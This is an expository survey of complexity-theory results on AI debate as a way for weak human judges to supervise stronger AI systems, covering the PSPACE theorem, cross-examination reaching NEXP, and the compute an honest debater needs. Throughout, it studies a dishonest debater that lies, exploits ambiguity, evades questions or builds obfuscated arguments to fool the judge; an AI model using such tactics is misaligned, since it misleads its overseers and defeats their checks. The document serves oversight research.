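# Complexity-theoretic models of AI debate and the compute the honest debater needs

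## Judges, debaters and the cost of computation

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue over the answer to a question, and a much weaker judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). To estimate which problems debate could handle, they used computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

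### One debate

In the 2018 version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge does not choose when to stop, because this judge could have felt ready to decide after the second statement and again after the third, siding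 with a different debater each time.

Neither debater lists every consideration. The full case for Alaska is a tree, in which each point has several possible replies and each reply has several more, and the debate follows one path down it. A debater who leaves the path loses. If Alice had answered the proposal of Bali with "no, Hawaii", she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best answer. The judge therefore reads very little of the tree, and how useful that part is depends on how well the debaters chose the path.

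Debate is useful to a weak judge when the work is too large or too difficult to check directly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues) is motivated by the concern that once AI systems match or exceed people on many tasks, people may no longer be able to judge the systems' actions efficiently, which would make human feedback a poor guide for training. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a codebase and a second system reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step, the reviewer disputes a single call to a software library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production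 system runs a different version of the library. A person can look up the version number in a minute without understanding the whole change.

The verdict then serves as the training reward for both systems. Irving and colleagues base the whole proposal on one claim about this game, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether it holds in any given setting as an empirical question. Complexity theory can define "harder" exactly.

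### Problems, time and memory

Complexity theorists work mainly with yes-or-no problems. A problem is an infinite family of questions, such as "is x a prime number?" for every x, and a single x is one input. The length of the written input is called n, so a number with 50 binary digits has length 50, although its value may be near 10^15. Restricting problems to yes-or-no answers loses little generality. For example, someone who wants a divisor of x can ask whether x has a divisor between 2 and y, halve the range according to the answer, and find one after about n such questions.

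The running time of a method is the number of basic steps it takes on the worst input of length n. In polynomial time, that number grows no faster than a fixed power of n, while in exponential time it grows like 2^n. At n = 50, n^3 is 125,000 and 2^n is about 10^15. A machine that performs a billion steps a second finishes the first computation in about an eighth of a millisecond and the second in 13 days. At n = 100, the first takes a millisecond and the second about 40 trillion years. Theorists therefore treat polynomial-time computations as feasible, although some polynomials, such as n^100, grow too fast for this to hold in practice.

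Four classes of problems recur in the theory of debate.

**P** is the class of problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time. One example is checking whether the prices on a receipt add up to the printed total.

**NP** contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a machine can check in polynomial time, however long the proof takes to find. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* illustrates this with a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a painstaking search through the pieces to assemble but only a glance to check once it is finished.

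**PSPACE** contains the problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on running time. An example from Irving and colleagues is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. A program can check whether the first player can force a win by playing one line to its end, recording the result, then taking back a move and trying the next. It needs memory for only one game at a time, but the number of games it must try grows exponentially with the number of turns.

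**NEXP** contains the problems in which every "yes" has a proof of at most exponential length that a machine can check in exponential time. One example is deciding whether copies of a few patterned tile designs can cover a square floor so that the patterns match wherever two tiles touch. If the side of the floor, counted in tiles, is given as a 50-digit binary number, the question fits on one line, but the obvious proof of "yes" is the finished floor, with up to about 10^30 tiles.

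EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and it forms a chain with the other classes: P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP. Each containment has a short proof. P lies inside NP because anyone who can solve a problem quickly can check a "yes" by solving it again, and EXP lies inside NEXP for the same reason. NP lies inside PSPACE because a program can try all the short proofs one at a time, reusing the same memory. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a program with polynomial memory can pass through only exponentially many states before it starts to repeat itself.

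Much less is known about whether the classes differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXP and that NP is smaller than NEXP, but not that any particular class in the chain is smaller than the next. At least one step from P to EXP must reach a larger class, but nobody has shown which. Most researchers believe that they all do. Any claim that a second debater extends the judge's reach from NP to PSPACE assumes that those two classes differ. If they were equal, a single adviser who handed over a written proof could settle every problem that a debate can.

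### What a correct protocol guarantees

In a debate over a yes-or-no problem, Alice defends the answer "yes" and Bob defends "no". A debate protocol fixes who speaks when, what each may claim or challenge, and how the judge decides. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) states in their simplest form the two properties that make a protocol correct. Completeness means that if the correct answer is "yes", Alice can win by playing honestly, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that if the correct answer is "no", Bob can win by playing honestly, with overwhelming probability, whatever Alice does. Either property alone is trivial to obtain, since a judge could guarantee completeness by always accepting Alice's answer or soundness by always rejecting it.

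For debates that involve chance, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the judge to accept a true claim with probability at least c and a false one with probability at most s, where c is above one half and s is below it. The gap between c and s can be modest, because repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens it. If the judge is right two times in three, the majority verdict of 101 independent debates is wrong about 3 times in 10,000.

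Nobody can write a program for human judgement, so the mathematics usually represents it with a judgement oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in a single step. The 2023 paper's motivating case is a system that drafts contracts, where people must decide what a passage means and misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. The debaters and the judge can all query the oracle. A query by the judge represents asking a person, while a query by a debater represents the model predicting from its training what a person would answer, so only the judge's queries count towards the human effort required.

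A good deal of older theory does not apply when a computation can call a black box. Complexity theorists showed around 1990 that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true PSPACE claim. The proof rewrites the computation as algebra, which requires every step to be visible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem is false in general for computations with black-box calls, and they recover efficient checking by making two provers compete.

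The model assumes that the oracle's answers define what counts as correct. If people would mistakenly judge a contract clause harmless, the clause counts as harmless in the model. The theorems therefore compare the outcome of a debate with the answer that unlimited human checking would have produced, which may not be true. The simplest form of the oracle also gives the same answer every time to the same question, which human raters don't always do.

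### Power and budget

A debate protocol's power is the class of problems that the judge can decide if both debaters play perfectly. The honest debater's budget is a separate matter. It is the computation that the debater with the correct answer needs to win against any permitted opponent. Irving and colleagues settled the power of their own protocol by proving that debate between unlimited debaters can decide every problem in PSPACE. Because they allowed the debaters "arbitrary computational power", their theorem does not establish how large the honest debater's budget must be.

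In Go, judging a debate can take far less computation than winning it honestly. Suppose Alice claims that the first player can force a win, and she and Bob test the claim by playing the game. The judge only has to check the moves and count the score. Alice has to find a winning move at every turn, and with ten plausible moves a turn over 50 turns, there are 10^50 possible games. Some protocols reduce the judge's work further. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol in which the judge inspects at most 23 bits for a function that a circuit of a million logic gates can compute. The debaters in that model again have unlimited computing power.

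Results about the computational power of debate are still useful. Irving and colleagues called their results analogies and did not expect any practical learning algorithm to reach all of PSPACE. They argued that a weak judge need not limit the method, since in principle its reach depends on how capable the debaters are and how well people can train them. This is a reason to be interested in debate, but it leaves open whether the honest or the dishonest debater gains when both are limited.

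Real debaters have limited computing power, and self-play trains a model against a copy of itself or another model with about the same amount. Suppose a protocol lets Alice build a false argument in n³ steps, while Bob needs 2ⁿ steps to refute it. At n = 50, she needs 125,000 steps and he needs about 10¹⁵. The power theorem still holds, since a Bob with unlimited compute would always win, but the actual Bob loses. Because the verdict is the reward, training then makes both systems better at lying. Li and colleagues describe the early protocols as failing when debaters have equal but bounded power, due to obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither side has enough compute to find.

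A debate between equally strong debaters may still be unfair, because the two sides may face different kinds of task. In Go, both players face the same kind of task, and an amateur can often tell which of two professionals is better by watching them play, although neither plays perfectly. In a debate, one side may have to find something the other has hidden, and hiding can take far less computation than finding. For example, a computer can multiply two 200-digit primes in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way to recover such primes from their product. A debate protocol has to keep such differences from deciding the outcome.

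Researchers have limited the honest debater's computation in two ways. The 2023 definition describes a protocol by the running time of the honest debaters, the running time of the judge, and the number of questions the judge asks the oracle. In the "doubly-efficient" case, the honest debaters must run in polynomial time and win even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate instead limits the honest challenger to an amount of computation comparable to what the dishonest side uses. This relative limit fits self-play between equals more closely, but only the absolute limit guarantees protection against an opponent with many times more computation than the honest side.

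Under either standard, the size of the bound matters as well as its type. A budget of n^10 steps is polynomial, but for an input of length n = 50 it comes to about 10^17 steps, which is more than the exponential budget 2^n.

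## 2018: Debate between unlimited debaters decides PSPACE

To prove a theorem about debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program, H, that reads a statement and outputs true or false in polynomial time. They put no limit on the debaters' computation. In this model, the problems a debate can decide depend on how many moves the debaters have.

### More moves, larger classes

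With no debaters, H has to answer the question q by itself, so it can decide exactly the problems in P. The 2018 paper compares this with supervised learning, in which a model learns from answers people can produce themselves.

With one move, Alice supplies a piece of evidence x, called a witness, and H checks it. The answer is "yes" if some x makes H accept, written ∃x H(q, x). This is the definition of NP. The paper compares this to reinforcement learning, where people can judge behaviour they could not have produced, such as a robot's backflip.

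With two moves, Bob gets to reply. Alice wins if she can find an x such that H accepts whatever y Bob answers, which is written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005), a survey of the computer scientist Larry Stockmeyer's work, gives a problem of this form: given a logical formula and a number k, is there an equivalent formula of length at most k? Alice writes down a formula of length at most k. H cannot check by brute force that it is equivalent to the original, because a formula with 50 variables has about 10^15 combinations of true and false. If the two formulas are not equivalent, Bob can name a combination on which they disagree, and H can confirm this by evaluating both. If they are equivalent, Bob has no winning reply.

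Each further move adds another "there is" or "for all". Any fixed number of moves gives one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes. Nobody has proved that the levels differ, and Fortnow notes that they would all equal P if P equalled NP. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class becomes PSPACE. The 2018 theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play, over polynomially many moves, gives the correct answer.

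### Counting primes

Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to x. A judge can quickly test whether a single number is prime, but if x has 100 bits there are about 10^30 numbers to test. In the protocol of Irving and colleagues, Alice states the count up to x and the count up to x/2, which together give a count for each half of the range. Bob picks a half whose count he says is wrong. Alice splits that half the same way, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge tests.

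There are 25 primes up to 100, and 15 of them are below 50. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100. The debate might go as follows.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two parts | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 15, 10 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 6, 4 | 76–100 |
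| 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 2, 2 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 | 1, 1 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 | 1, 0 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 89–90, 1 at 91 | 1, 0 | 91 |

Alice has now claimed that 91 is prime. It is 7 × 13, so she loses.

At each split, Alice could choose which part of the range got the extra prime, but her two counts had to add up to the count she had already claimed. If that total was wrong, at least one of the two counts was wrong too. She could have claimed 20 primes up to 50 and 6 above it, but then both counts would have been wrong. If she had said 25 and given honest counts at every split, Bob could only have led her to a number she was right about.

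The judge adds, subtracts and tests one number. Each split halves the range, so a range of 100 numbers needs at most seven splits, and the range of all numbers up to 100 bits long needs 100 splits.

The protocol only works if Alice commits to both counts before Bob chooses. Otherwise, she could wait and put the extra prime in the half he did not pick. The 2018 paper's only experiment gives some idea of how much commitment matters. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. With randomly chosen pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Two programs, one honest and one lying, then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, searching ahead for good moves. The honest program won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during play.

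### From a long simulation to all of PSPACE

The same halving works on a step-by-step process. Suppose Alice claims to know the state of a simulated physical system after 2^60 steps, or about 10^18. A computer that runs a billion steps a second would need 36 years to check her claim. To make checking faster, Alice also states what the system looks like halfway through, and Bob compares this with the true halfway state. Suppose her final state is wrong. If her halfway state is also wrong, Bob picks the first half. Otherwise he picks the second half, which starts from a correct state and ends in a wrong one. They then split the chosen half in the same way. After 60 splits they disagree about a single step, and the judge runs that step.

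Irving and colleagues suggest treating long arguments the same way. A debater can state what the first half of an argument establishes, and the two sides can then choose which half to examine, even if the argument seems to need every step in order.

The general proof applies this method to any computer program that solves a problem with polynomial memory. A snapshot of the program records its memory contents and its current position in the instructions. If a snapshot takes 100 bits, there are at most 2^100 different snapshots, so a program that finishes does so within 2^100 steps.

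Alice claims that the program outputs "yes". She writes down the final snapshot and then the one in the middle, and Bob picks a half to dispute, which they split in the same way. After 100 splits, the snapshots at the two ends of the disputed stretch should be identical or one step apart, and the judge checks this against the program's instructions. If the program does output "yes", Alice can always write true snapshots, and Bob never finds a false half. If it outputs "no", no series of correct steps leads from the starting snapshot to a "yes", so whatever Alice writes in the middle, at least one half is impossible, and Bob picks it.

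Alice has written about 100 snapshots of 100 bits each, and Bob has made 100 two-way choices. The debate is about 10,000 bits long, although the computation may have taken 10^30 steps. With snapshots of s bits, the debate is about s² bits long, so its length is polynomial whenever the program uses polynomial memory.

The other half of the proof shows that debates of this kind cannot decide anything outside PSPACE. If a debate has polynomially many moves and a polynomial-time judge, a program can work out who wins by trying the lines of play one at a time. A position is a win for Alice if it is her turn and at least one of her moves leads to a win for her, or if it is Bob's turn and all of his moves do. The program reuses the same memory for each line, so it needs only polynomial space. A debate of 100 one-bit moves, for example, takes 100 bits plus room for the judge's calculation. Going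 beyond PSPACE requires a change in the rules, such as adding cross-examination, which puts questions to separate copies of a debater.

Since the game always ends and has no draws, one side has a winning strategy. Completeness and soundness therefore hold with certainty in this model, and the judge does not need repeated debates or majority votes.

### Alternation

The 2018 paper proves only that debate can decide every PSPACE problem, in two sentences that rely on a textbook theorem. Both this result and its converse, that debate can decide only PSPACE problems, had already appeared in Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer's *Alternation* (1981), which combined work they first presented in 1976.

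Chandra and colleagues studied an imaginary computer, the alternating Turing machine, which can branch into several next steps at once. In some states, the machine accepts if at least one branch leads to acceptance, and in others only if every branch does. If Alice chooses the branch in the first kind of state and Bob chooses it in the second, the computation becomes a game between them. Chandra and colleagues proved that such machines, running in polynomial time, solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve with polynomial memory. They adapted their proof, the snapshot argument above, from an earlier one by Walter Savitch.

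By 2005 the theory closely resembled debate. Fortnow describes two players who take turns writing bits for a polynomial number of steps, after which a polynomial-time judge reads the bits and names a winner. Irving and colleagues added an application, proposing to train AI systems as the players and replace the judge with a person.

The 1981 paper also shows that without a limit on moves, a game on a board of polynomial size can express every problem in EXP. Checkers on an N × N board is an example, because its rules do not limit the number of turns. Fortnow reports that J. M. Robson proved in 1984 that deciding who wins it is as hard as any problem in EXP, so no polynomial-time method exists. With a polynomial limit on turns, the problem would be in PSPACE, and nobody has proved that any problem in PSPACE needs more than polynomial time.

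### What each debater must compute

Bob's task in the prime-counting debate is hard, even though the judge's is easy. He has to know that there are 15 primes up to 50 to choose correctly at the first split. If he picks a half where Alice's count is right, she can answer honestly from then on and win. When Alice knows the true counts, she can keep her error in one half at every split. Bob then has a 1 in 2 chance of guessing the correct half each time, so his chance of winning by guessing over a 100-bit range is about 1 in 10^30.

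Nobody knows how to count the primes up to x in polynomial time. Any method that finds them one by one needs at least about x/log x steps (*The combinatorial algorithm for computing π(x)*, 2015). Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko published a method in the 1980s that takes about √x steps, but nearly 30 years passed before anyone made it practical. *Computing π(N)* (Hirsch, Kessler and Mendlovic, 2022) reaches a similar speed with more elementary mathematics. Both methods are much faster than finding the primes one by one, but if x has n bits, they still take about 2^(n/2) steps, which is about 10^15 for n = 100.

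Counting primes at this scale is a major computation. In February 2022 David Baugh and Kim Walisch supplied the number of primes up to 10^29, a 97-bit number, to OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. According to the records page of primecount, a program for counting primes, record computations often take weeks or months. A laptop can test whether a single number of that size is prime in well under a second. In a debate over the range up to 10^29, Bob would need a new count at almost every split, although the counts become easier once the range is short. An honest Alice would need the same counts to defend a true answer.

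Bob may need much less computation if Alice cannot count the primes either. Her figures for large ranges would then be estimates, almost certainly wrong in both halves, so he could pick either half until the range was short enough to check number by number. However, the honest debater needs enough compute to face every opponent the protocol permits, and the 2018 theorem permits one with unlimited computation. A liar with limited computation is also not this easy to catch in every problem, as a 2020 example based on factoring shows.

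Bob's compute is easier to calculate in the simulation debate. To find the true state at each midpoint, he runs the simulation forward from the last state he knows to be correct. This takes 2^59 steps for the first midpoint, 2^58 for the second, and so on. The total is just under 2^60 steps, or about one full run of the simulation, so the halving adds almost nothing. If the simulation had n³ steps, the same strategy would take Bob about n³ steps. But a program with polynomial memory can run for exponentially many steps, and a protocol for all of PSPACE has to cover those programs as well. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues identify the original framework's limitation as its requirement that the honest side be able to simulate an exponential number of steps.

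The obvious way to play an arbitrary debate perfectly is to search the tree of possible moves, which takes exponential time. A faster way may exist. Ruling one out would prove that P and PSPACE differ, which is still an open problem.

### The central claim and the authors' caveats

The paper's central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, does not follow from this theorem, because the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computation, for whom neither is hard. Irving and colleagues hope that if the claim holds for real debaters, training will settle on strategies in which both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and the debaters will be about as capable as AI systems trained without safety measures.

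Irving, Christiano and Amodei call their complexity results "analogies only" and point out that the judge in the model never makes a mistake. Real systems will not play optimally, so it matters what happens when play is only close to optimal. They hope that debaters would then sometimes miss arguments but would not set out to mislead, and they admit this hope is "far from a solid argument". The later paper on prover-estimator debate, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, calls the assumption of unlimited debaters "too-strong".

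In theory, the equality with PSPACE holds even if the judge cannot follow a whole debate of 100 statements and can only grasp three at a time, provided each statement has polynomial length. This is because the judge can check the debate locally, as a referee checks a game of Go move by move. Irving and colleagues suspect that people would make more mistakes if they judged real arguments this way.

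Halving is also an awkward way to argue about statistics. To dispute the mean of a million measurements, the debaters would have to split the data about 20 times to reach a single measurement. They would also have to name each subset in a way the judge could understand.

The simulation protocol fails altogether for random processes. Suppose Alice is asked for a typical result of 1,000 coin flips and says that every flip came up heads. Bob can keep halving the sequence, but he will only reach a single flip that came up heads, which is plausible. The full sequence has a probability of about 1 in 10^301. In general, a dishonest Alice can choose the noise so that each step looks reasonable but the outcome is extremely improbable.

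In the coin example, Bob could object that the share of heads is far too high. Irving and colleagues considered such objections, but they do not believe that every misleading simulation has a statistic that reveals it. Bob could also present a second plausible run with a very different outcome, but a dishonest Bob could do the same to discredit a fair sample. A simple fix in theory is to write the random numbers into the question, which makes the simulation deterministic. The debaters would then have to predict exactly what those numbers lead to, and Irving and colleagues doubt that any practical system could learn to do so, especially when the process is chaotic. They left the design of a natural protocol for random processes as an open problem.

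## 2019–2020: Cross-examination raises the class to NEXP

Claims in ordinary language are harder to pin down than a claim like "there are 6 primes from 51 to 75", as researchers at OpenAI found in 2019 when they asked people to debate physics puzzles. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the project. The debaters understood the physics, the judges did not, and one debater defended a wrong answer. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Their early free-form debates were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would ignore a question, or pretend not to understand it, and go back to the most persuasive part of the case.

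To prevent this, the team made the debaters choose one claim and argue only about it, much as Bob picks half of a range of numbers. But a claim out of context is often ambiguous, and the dishonest debater learned to exploit the ambiguity.

### The iceberg in the tub

In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water, and the air escapes. Alice argues that the iceberg's displacement increases, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, its displacement doesn't change and her first step is false. If it means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but the tub need not overflow. Alice doesn't say which she means until Bob attacks a step. If he disputes the increase, she says she meant the ice alone. If he disputes the overflow, she says she meant the ice and the air.

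Bob could try to explain the trick, but the rules limited each side's argument to 250 characters, and the team found that such explanations did not work reliably. The judge also could not just penalise vagueness, because an honest debater with so little space has to be vague about some things too.

The team's remedy was cross-examination. Bob picks something Alice said earlier and puts a short question about it to a copy of Alice saved when she said it. The copy has not seen Bob's attack, so it cannot tailor its answer to it. Bob can ask the same question roughly ten times and show whichever answer he likes to the judge, who doesn't have to read the rest.

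Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a small prime-counting debate. Alice claims that there are 5 primes up to 10, when there are 4. Suppose she says that 3 of them are no larger than 5 and that 2 are "between 5 and 10". Both counts are right if 5 is in both ranges. A copy of Alice has to say what "between" means. If the second range includes 5, the ranges overlap and she can't add the two counts. If it excludes 5, the only prime in it is 7, and her count of 2 is wrong. If some copies include 5 and others exclude it, Bob shows the judge the contradiction.

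Alice might still answer evasively. Bob could then quote that answer whenever she later relied on the claim, but Barnes and colleagues accepted that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method. They reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice but gave no success rate.

### Approximating a copy with people

Barnes later told the podcast host Daniel Filan that questioning saved copies had made the team's version of debate feel a lot more promising. People can't be copied, so the team designed two substitutes to use in experiments with human debaters.

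In one method, if Bob gets an answer he did not expect, the debaters go back to the round he asked about, Alice commits to her answer, and they replay the debate from there. If a debate runs to the end without going back, each side could predict the other's answers, which has the same effect as committing to them in advance. The method works only if both debaters act in good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back forever.

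The other uses teams of two. Alice's partner and Bob's partner leave the room before the debate begins. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning, he can challenge her. Alice's partner then reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. Bob's partner reads the whole debate and guesses which of the two answers came from Alice's partner. Bob's team wins the debate if the guess is correct.

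The researchers had not tested this version when they published it, and readers soon found a weakness. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should issue a challenge whether or not it suspects anything. One reader proposed yes-or-no questions instead, with an automatic loss for a team whose two members disagree, but saw that a dishonest debater could then ask something so obscure that two honest people might well answer it differently.

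### A formula with 10^30 clauses

Ambiguity also has a counterpart in complexity theory. In the 2018 protocol for long computations, Alice writes down complete snapshots of a computer's memory. If the memory is larger than the whole debate, she can only describe it, and each description may fit exponentially many snapshots. After a couple of splits, Bob can't tell which half contains the flaw without asking exponentially many questions.

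The simplest example of how copies solve this is a logical formula. The formula consists of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". An assignment gives every variable a value, and it satisfies the formula if all the clauses hold. Suppose the formula has 2^n clauses, and a short, fast program prints any clause given its number. For n = 100, there are about 10^30 clauses, but a clause number takes only 100 bits. Deciding whether such a formula has a satisfying assignment is as hard as any problem in NEXP, so a protocol for this question gives a protocol for all of them. The question about covering a huge floor with patterned tiles can take this form, with variables that record which tile lies on each square.

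Alice claims that a satisfying assignment exists, and Bob names a clause. The judge runs the program to see which three variables the clause contains, and asks three fresh copies of Alice for the value of one variable each. Each copy knows the formula and its own variable, but not which clause Bob named or what the judge asked the other copies. Alice wins if the three values satisfy the clause.

Without the copies, Alice could easily cheat. With three variables, there are eight possible clauses that mention all of them, and every assignment breaks one of the eight. For example, if x is true, y is false and z is true, the clause "x is false, or y is true, or z is false" fails. But any single clause is easy to satisfy. If Alice hears Bob's clause before she gives her values, she can choose values that satisfy it, and the debate ends before anyone asks about the other seven. With only three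 variables, Bob could prevent this by making her write down all the values first, but a debate of polynomial length is too short to list 10^30 values.

The judge must ask a separate, fresh copy of Alice about each variable, so that the answer for x cannot depend on the clause. A copy that heard all three names could work out what the clause might be and adapt its answers. With separate copies, Alice's answers define a value for every variable, although she never writes the full assignment down. If no assignment satisfies the formula, hers violates at least one clause, and Bob names it.

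Answering at random doesn't help Alice either. Barnes and colleagues counter this by asking the same question repeatedly until two answers conflict. Suppose the judge asks ten copies of Alice about each variable and rules against her if any two disagree. The value her copies are most likely to give for each variable forms a table, and Bob names a clause that the table violates. To survive, Alice needs all ten copies to give the less likely value for at least one of the clause's three variables, which has a probability of at most 3 in 1,024. An honest Alice passes every time because she answers from one satisfying assignment.

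The calculation requires the copies to draw their random numbers separately. It also requires Bob to know which clause Alice's table breaks, which he can't work out from unlimited computing power alone, because different tables break different clauses. Barnes and colleagues assume that each debater, as a copy of the same model, knows everything the other knows, including how the other would answer any question. A reader objected that two identical models could reasonably use their computation differently, each working on its own position. Someone suggested in reply that both debaters run on a single network, so that they share its internal state as well as its learned weights. Bob could himself question copies of Alice to learn the table, but he might need to ask about almost every variable.

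### At least NEXP

Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination allows debate to solve problems in NEXP, rather than just those in PSPACE. This is a lower bound, so it leaves open whether the protocol can decide harder problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise wrote in 2023 that cross-examination extends debate to "all of NEXP", which is also a lower bound.

Evan Hubinger was more explicit in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), which sorts proposed training methods by computational power. In his terms, a method "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, a polynomial-time human can follow a strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly. Debate with cross-examination accesses NEXP. Two other methods, which let a text contain pointers to other texts of any length, access every problem that a computer can solve in finite time. Hubinger describes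 all the results in his list as lower bounds. The human may be unable to check that an answer is correct, and must then rely on knowing that the model is optimal.

The way cross-examination handles "no" answers suggests that it can decide problems outside NEXP. A problem in NEXP is guaranteed to have a proof only when the answer is "yes". In the debate, Bob can win when the answer is "no" by finding the fault in Alice's assignment, without proving that every assignment fails. Reversing the verdict of a debate that decides a question gives a debate that decides the opposite question, so cross-examination also covers coNEXP, the class of problems in which every "no" has an exponentially long proof. If cross-examination decided exactly the problems in NEXP, then NEXP and coNEXP would be the same class, which nobody has proved.

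### Provers in separate rooms

Complexity theorists had known since around 1990 that a judge can verify more problems with several provers if the provers are isolated from each other. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) reviews this work. In a multi-prover interactive proof, several provers cooperate to convince the judge that the answer is "yes", but they cannot talk to each other. Using two isolated provers instead of one extends the class of problems the judge can verify from PSPACE to NEXP, even if each prover answers only one question.

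MIP = NEXP is an equality, and MIP lies within NEXP because the provers' plan can serve as the proof that NEXP requires. The plan is a table of answers of at most exponential length, and a machine can check it against all the judge's possible questions in exponential time. Nobody argues for "no" in this model, so nobody directs the judge to a broken clause, and a judge who picked clauses at random might need around 10^30 attempts to find the only broken one. The provers therefore have to encode their assignment algebraically, so that any error spoils much of the encoded table and a few random questions will probably find it. Cross-examination doesn't need this encoding, because Bob knows Alice's table and can direct the judge to the error.

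In 1997, Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied games between competing provers, in which one prover argues for "yes", the other argues for "no", and each sees only its own messages to and from the judge. They proved that these games can decide every problem in EXP. Earlier work on algorithms for zero-sum games had already shown that they can decide nothing more, so the class equals EXP. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, Feige and Kilian's proof uses the same algebraic technique as the proof for a single prover. When the judge asks each prover only one round of questions, the class falls to PSPACE.

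Feige and Kilian's provers keep their messages private from each other, but each remembers its own answers. A prover can therefore fit its tenth answer to the previous nine, which a fresh copy of a debater can't do. The closest older model to cross-examination is a contest between two teams whose members cannot communicate, because the copies of one debater are in much the same position as such a team. Gutoski reports that Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor proved in 1995 that these contests can decide everything in EXP^NP. That class contains the problems an exponential-time machine can solve with an oracle for NP, and it includes both NEXP and coNEXP. Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *Competition Adds Complexity* (2007) found a similar gap for teams that act with partial information. Deciding whether one cooperating team has a successful strategy is as hard as any problem in NEXP, and adding an opposing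 team makes it as hard as any problem in NEXP with an oracle for NP.

The need for copies to agree may also make training unstable. Barnes and colleagues compare the problem to rock-paper-scissors between teams of two, where teammates must play the same move or lose and cannot coordinate in secret. A team that always plays rock loses to paper, but if teammates pick at random, they match only one time in three. Barnes and colleagues think the cross-examination game has no equilibrium, which would leave self-play without a stable point to settle on.

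### Cross-examination without copies

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the 2020 version of cross-examination among the alternatives to plain debate, but later papers also use the name for protocols without saved copies. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use it for a debate in which Alice writes out a whole computation and Bob points to one error. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate Bob points to, one is its claimed output and two are its inputs. Alice commits herself by writing everything down, an approach that the doubly-efficient protocols of 2023 had already used for polynomial-time computations.

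*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) calls Bob the "cross-examiner". Alice claims that a randomised program outputs "yes" with probability at least two thirds. As the computation proceeds one bit at a time, Bob either accepts her claim and lets the computation continue, or stops the debate to dispute the claim. The judge then settles the dispute.

### The cost of an exponentially long commitment

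The saved copies of 2020 are needed to commit Alice to her assignment only when it is too long for her to write out. An assignment that long also takes a great deal of compute to find. An honest Alice has to find one that satisfies the formula, and all her copies have to answer from the same one. The obvious way is to try every assignment in a fixed order and stop at the first that works, but even for n = 10, a formula with 2^10 variables has about 10^308 assignments.

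Bob's task is easier if he already knows Alice's table, because he can test the clauses one by one until one fails, but there are still 2^n clauses to test. The judge only has to look up one clause and collect at most 30 answers.

No strategy lets both honest debaters run in polynomial time on every problem in NEXP, at least if they and the judge don't use randomness. If one did, anyone could decide such a problem in polynomial time by running the honest Alice against the honest Bob and seeing who won. NEXP would then lie inside P, which is impossible because P is smaller than EXP, and NEXP contains EXP.

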